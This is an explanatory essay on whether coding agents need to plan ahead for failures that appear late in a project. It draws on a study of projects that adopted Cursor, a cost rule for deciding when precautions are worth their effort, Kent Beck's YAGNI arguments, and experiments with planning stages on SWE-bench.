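Benchmarks run for hours or days, but real projects can reveal effects that take months to appear. Hao He and colleagues identified 806 projects on GitHub that had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file, and compared how each group changed over time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general increase in activity on GitHub.

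In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development. If so, no test would have revealed this slowdown when the code was added.

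More code brings more warnings and complexity, but complexity rose even after He and colleagues accounted for the pace of development. The reason the speed gain faded is less certain. Some teams may have adopted Cursor just as they started a big feature, and their output would then have dropped back when they finished it, whatever the quality of the code. Matching projects on their previous six months of activity can't rule that out. Some developers may also have stopped using Cursor while leaving the configuration file in place.

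The typical project in the study had three contributors. Most teams adopted Cursor before its agent mode became the default in February 2025, so the results cover a mixture of early agents and simpler assistance. Today's agents can do far more of the work in a project. They may write better code, but a small team is also less likely to be able to read it all, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

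## Whether step-by-step feedback is enough

A step-by-step agent picks each action from the current code and latest feedback, without weighing distant consequences. It could not foresee the slowdown that He and colleagues suspect in projects that adopted Cursor. An agent that plans ahead chooses between options by their expected later consequences, including those no current test shows.

### The argument for planning ahead

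Suppose an agent can store the web shop's order numbers in either 32 or 64 bits. The argument that it needs to plan ahead runs as follows:

1. Both designs pass the same tests and give the agent the same feedback in every other way.
2. One design will cost much more than the other if a certain trigger occurs.
3. The trigger, and any sign of it, comes only after the agent has finished.
4. A step-by-step agent has only the current code and its feedback to go on.
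5. Therefore, its feedback gives it no reason to prefer the design that costs less later.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it would apply equally to a person who looked only at test results. But the premises are not always true, because two designs can pass the same tests and still give different feedback. An agent that times the order page with 10 orders and then with 10,000 will see that one version slows down, and it can act on that without thinking about the future.

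Even when the premises hold, a habit, a default or an instruction will settle the choice, and the result may still be good. An agent that uses Rails today gets 64-bit keys without considering growth, because they are the default. Before 2017, accepting the default would have produced the kind of column that stopped Basecamp.

Instructions can have large unintended effects. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which agents built structurally different systems for the same task when the request was worded differently. People seldom review such choices as architecture because nobody presented them as decisions.

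Good habits help, but they are not enough for a large program. Suppose a programmer makes 20 choices by habit and gets each one right nine times in ten. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Most of the wrong choices will probably never do harm, because the conditions that would trigger it will never occur.

### When extra care is worthwhile

Let x be the cost of extra care now, q the chance that the trigger occurs, and C the late cost if it does. Care that would prevent the failure is worthwhile on average if

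x < qC.

Suppose two hours of care would remove a 5% chance of 200 hours of repair. The expected repair time without the care is 0.05 × 200 = 10 hours, so the care saves a net eight hours on average.

But the two hours of care bring no visible benefit in 19 cases out of 20. A developer who skips them on 20 such decisions has a 36% chance of never seeing a failure, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the care was unnecessary. Personal experience is therefore a poor guide to rare and expensive failures, even for someone who stays with the project for years.

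Nobody knows q exactly, but applying the rule only requires judging whether q exceeds x/C, which is 1% in this example. Declaring a 64-bit column instead of a 32-bit one might take a minute. If running out of numbers would take 200 hours to repair, the 64-bit column is worthwhile when the chance of running out is greater than one in 12,000.

Under the same rule, doing nothing is often the better choice. Suppose full support for several currencies would take 40 hours to build now or 60 hours to add later, and there is a 20% chance that the shop will need it. Waiting would take an expected 12 hours of work, so the shop should wait. A precaution is also worth less time if it only reduces the risk instead of removing it. A review that would catch half of the failures in the first example is worth at most five hours.

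Hours don't fully measure the harm from a leak, because customers bear much of it and the shop may not survive a large leak. Its owners could reasonably spend more than qC to avoid a failure that would close the business.

C depends heavily on whether a decision is reversible. A team can undo a reversible decision later with modest effort, such as the name of an internal function. An irreversible decision destroys or gives away something the team can't get back, such as customers' old addresses. Many decisions start out reversible and become less so as lock-in grows. The order-number column therefore deserves more thought before the first courier copies it than a function name ever does.

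*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) proposes a similar rule for start-ups, that they should build cheaply when the code is unlikely to survive and robustly when the ability to change course is valuable. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it against the records of real companies.

### Building only what is needed

Extreme programming, which Kent Beck created in the 1990s, challenges the assumption that late changes are expensive. In *Extreme Programming* (2000), Beck recalls a college professor who taught that a mistake costing $1 to fix in the requirements would cost $100,000 to fix in production. The method aims to keep the cost of changes from rising so steeply through frequent testing and constant small improvements to the design. Its slogan is "You Aren't Gonna Need It", or Yagni. *Yagni* (Fowler, 2015) explains that developers should not build a capability now just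 because they presume they will need it later.

Beck argues in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* that the point of YAGNI was never to save the effort of writing code. Developers who prepare for a feature usually end up needing a different one, so they have to work around the unsuitable structure and then remove it. Beck thinks even a correct guess leaves them worse off than if they had not committed to it.

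This is a strong argument against elaborate preparation, but it depends on change staying cheap. Beck accepted this in his first book on the method, writing that if change were ruinously expensive, it would be "crazy to charge ahead without careful forethought" (quoted in an extract published by O'Reilly). Beck and the advocates of planning therefore disagree mainly about the size of C.

Building only what is needed now works best for code that one team controls. It suits dependencies that only a small part of the program uses, and many scaling decisions, since a team can replace a slow search when customers start to notice. It works less well for concurrency, because a team can fix one race in an afternoon but may have to rewrite hundreds of functions to change the concurrency model. It fails for schemas that discard facts, for public interfaces once outsiders use them, and for security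 boundaries once strangers have read the data.

Somebody also has to decide when to restructure. In *Options Versus Cash Flows*, Beck (2022) suggests tidying the code first if tidying it and then making the change would take less time than changing the untidy code. If tidying takes one hour and cuts the next change from three hours to one, the developer saves an hour. This rule requires looking only one change ahead, so even an agent with little foresight could use it.

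The rule misses benefits that are spread over many later changes. In *Genie Tarpit*, Beck says developers can neglect flexibility for a while without noticing, so the feedback may not prompt them to restructure until the code is in poor shape. In *Features Versus Futures*, a talk about working with coding agents, Beck (2026) describes making messes in a week that would once have taken a team of ten two years to make. Beck recommends improving the structure after each feature, and found that an agent would help with this when asked but would not suggest it. This is one programmer's experience, and Beck says nobody yet knows the best remedy.

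### Postponing decisions

A team can also put off a decision until it knows more. The "last responsible moment" is the latest point at which it can decide before waiting does too much harm. *Agents and Acquiring Debt* (willowbl00, 2026) argues that coding agents push this moment later, because a team can build several prototypes with little effort and compare them before committing to one. If the shop's developers can't choose between two PDF packages, an agent can try both on a thousand old invoices, and the developers can decide from the results.

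Postponement works well for dependencies and many scaling choices. It also works for a public interface that nobody outside needs yet, since the shop can keep it private until the first courier asks. The same post warns that waiting has "holding costs", and that a team can spend so long on prototypes that it never makes clear decisions about the product.

Some decisions cannot be postponed. For example, storing the first order requires choosing a column type. Once the shop stores real addresses, the server either refuses strangers or lets them in, so a developer who postpones the access rule has still chosen one of the two. A program that handles two purchases at once already has a concurrency design, even if nobody discussed it. Recognising that a decision is about to become irreversible also takes some foresight, so a step-by-step agent may need to rely on a person or a written rule for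 when to stop and ask.

### Conventions learned in training

An agent may not need to predict a failure that has already happened to thousands of people. Its training data contains their repairs, manuals and incident reports. It can learn the rules they wrote after something went wrong, such as returning long lists in pages, denying access by default, and subtracting stock only if some is left.

Step-by-step feedback is probably the best reply to the argument, since many serious mistakes are ordinary. It works for common failures in schemas, public interfaces, security boundaries and concurrency, and it adds almost no overhead. It also works for scaling problems, where an agent can learn to fetch only a customer's ten latest orders even if the test customer has just three.

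The main weakness is that a model may have learned a convention and still not apply it. In Dhuri's experiment, the models handled time zones correctly when the task was about time zones, but often failed to account for them in other tasks. Conventions also go out of date, which is why agents relying on their training data specify old versions of dependencies. No convention covers facts specific to one business, such as whether a club's membership list is private or whether a shop plans to open abroad next year.

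### Bringing late failures into the loop

A test can sometimes trigger a failure that would normally appear after the agent's work ends. The shop's developers can load 50,000 orders for one customer, start four copies of the server, or request another customer's order. Once such a test exists, the agent gets different feedback on the two designs and can choose the better one without any foresight.

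Simulations and adversarial tests work best when a machine can create the conditions that trigger a failure. It can do this for many scaling and concurrency failures, and tools such as deterministic simulation can also try timings that nobody thought of. These methods also work for security boundaries if someone has stated what the program must refuse. They can expose a fixed limit in a schema, but not facts that the schema leaves out. They are much weaker for public interfaces, because the provider can't run private programs it has never seen, and for dependencies, because testing the current version of a package can't show what its maintainer will do later.

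A team can't test every possible future, so it has to choose which scenarios are worth testing. The rule x < qC applies here too, with x as the effort of building the test. A team that spends an hour writing a test for a likely failure may save every later agent from considering it.

### Repairs after release

The last reply is to let failures occur in production and have another agent repair them. This works when monitoring shows the problem early, the harm is small and the repair is quick. Examples include a page that gradually slows down, a published vulnerability in a dependency, and a key column that sets off an alarm at 70% of its range. Whether it works for a race condition depends on the damage. If two customers buy the same mug, the shop can apologize and give a refund, but corrupted data may go unnoticed until it is in the backups too.

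Repair after release fails when a missing security check produces no error, when facts have been lost, or when users of an interface have built on the mistake. Someone also has to decide what to measure and set up the monitoring before the failure happens.

The later agent may also not know why the code is written the way it is. As willowbl00 puts it, agents asked about a program answer "what, not why", because the code and its history seldom record the alternatives that the developers rejected. An agent tidying the web shop might find that the browser and the server both check who owns an order, mistake the server's check for a duplicate and delete it. The page would look the same afterwards. The post recommends that teams record their reasons when they make a decision, and notes that agents can help write these records as well as read them.

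### Who does the planning

If an agent builds the shop with 64-bit order numbers, the finished column doesn't show whether it planned ahead. The model may only have copied the usual form from its training data. Or whoever wrote the specification may have mentioned a million orders a day, or the test designer may have set the counter just below the 32-bit limit, so that the smaller column failed at once.

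A debate about AI in general raises the same question. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that success at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, probably requires something that keeps returning to the same target despite obstacles. Several commenters reply that this persistence could belong to a whole system rather than to the model inside it. A program can repeatedly prompt a model for the next step, and companies pursue long-term goals through people who each handle a small part. In the web shop, the owner may provide that persistence by remembering the last outage and returning each month with a new request.

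People often supply the planning for agents that seem to work alone. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers concentrated their effort on the plan so they could supervise less later. One developer described agents that then ran "for days without interruption". Some developers had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find weak assumptions. In such a project, the agent's long run partly reflects decisions a person made or checked before it started.

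*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers write a specification for an agent before it writes code. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners and studied online discussions and 266 active projects. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more work. The researchers suggest that much of the benefit to individual developers may come from having to clarify what they want. That is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' accounts, since the study did not measure how well the resulting programs worked. Practitioners mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change, so a specification that was right in the first month can mislead an agent a year later.

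### Experiments with planning stages

Experiments show more clearly what a planning stage adds, at least for repairing bugs. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified with and without a planning tool. With the tool, the model wrote a task list at the start, could update it, and received it again at every turn.

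| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's success rate changed by more than chance could easily explain. The plan mainly kept that model working. Without one, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with a plan.

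For the two strongest models, the plan cut costs by about 30%, largely because they did less checking after their edits. Fan and colleagues call the skipped checks redundant, and the benchmark supports this, since success on its tests hardly changed. But the benchmark could not show whether any of those checks would have revealed a problem that appears later.

The quality of the plan seems to matter more than having one. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) resumed 223 failed runs by a small model, Qwen3-coder, each from shortly before its first edit to the source code. The agent solved 9 of the problems with no plan, 12 with plans from a separate copy of the same model that had read the agent's findings, and 79 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

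A bad plan can also do harm. Patel and colleagues resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when resumed without a plan, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from a weaker model. The benefit of the planning stage therefore depended on whether it brought in better judgement.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found similar harm from incomplete plans. They examined 21,120 runs by four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the repair. All four models solved fewer problems without this plan, but omitting one step could hurt more than removing the whole plan. Some of that harm occurred only in DeepSeek-R1, which often began to write malformed commands when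 the instructions changed.

These experiments measured whether an agent solved its current problem, so they do not test the argument for planning ahead. SlopCodeBench comes closer because its tasks continue with later requests. Orlanski and colleagues report that a plan-first prompt cut GPT-5.5's share of fully correct checkpoints on this benchmark from 14.8% to 8.2%, though the prompt did not mention those requests. A direct test would have some agents compare designs by their later consequences and others only meet the current requirements, then give both groups the same unexpected change in requirements.

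### What a written plan proves

Most agents' plans are lists of things to do. The standard plan in the study by Liu and colleagues has four steps, and none requires the agent to consider what might happen after the repair.

An agent may not even follow its plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the step of reproducing the bug. When Liu and colleagues told agents to fix the bug before writing the test, Devstral-small often kept to its usual order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four models, but it solved far fewer problems without the plan. A plan can evidently improve an agent's work even when the agent does not follow it closely.

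*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved with the code in open-source projects. It found none in which people or agents used the plan to clarify requirements or explore different designs. Developers may have done that work in conversations they did not save, so the files are weak evidence about how they made decisions. The study does not show whether such plans improve the results.

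An agent that had weighed consequences would normally name in its plan an alternative, the condition that would make it the better choice, and a rough estimate of the work involved. But a model, like a person, can write all this after choosing a design from habit. Changing a relevant fact and checking whether the design changes is more informative. Someone could ask an agent to build one shop for a single weekend fair and another for a company that intends to sell in five countries by spring. If the agent discusses future growth at length in both plans but stores prices without a currency in both programs, the discussion probably did not affect the choice. The comparison needs several runs of each request, because agents often produce different designs from the same request.
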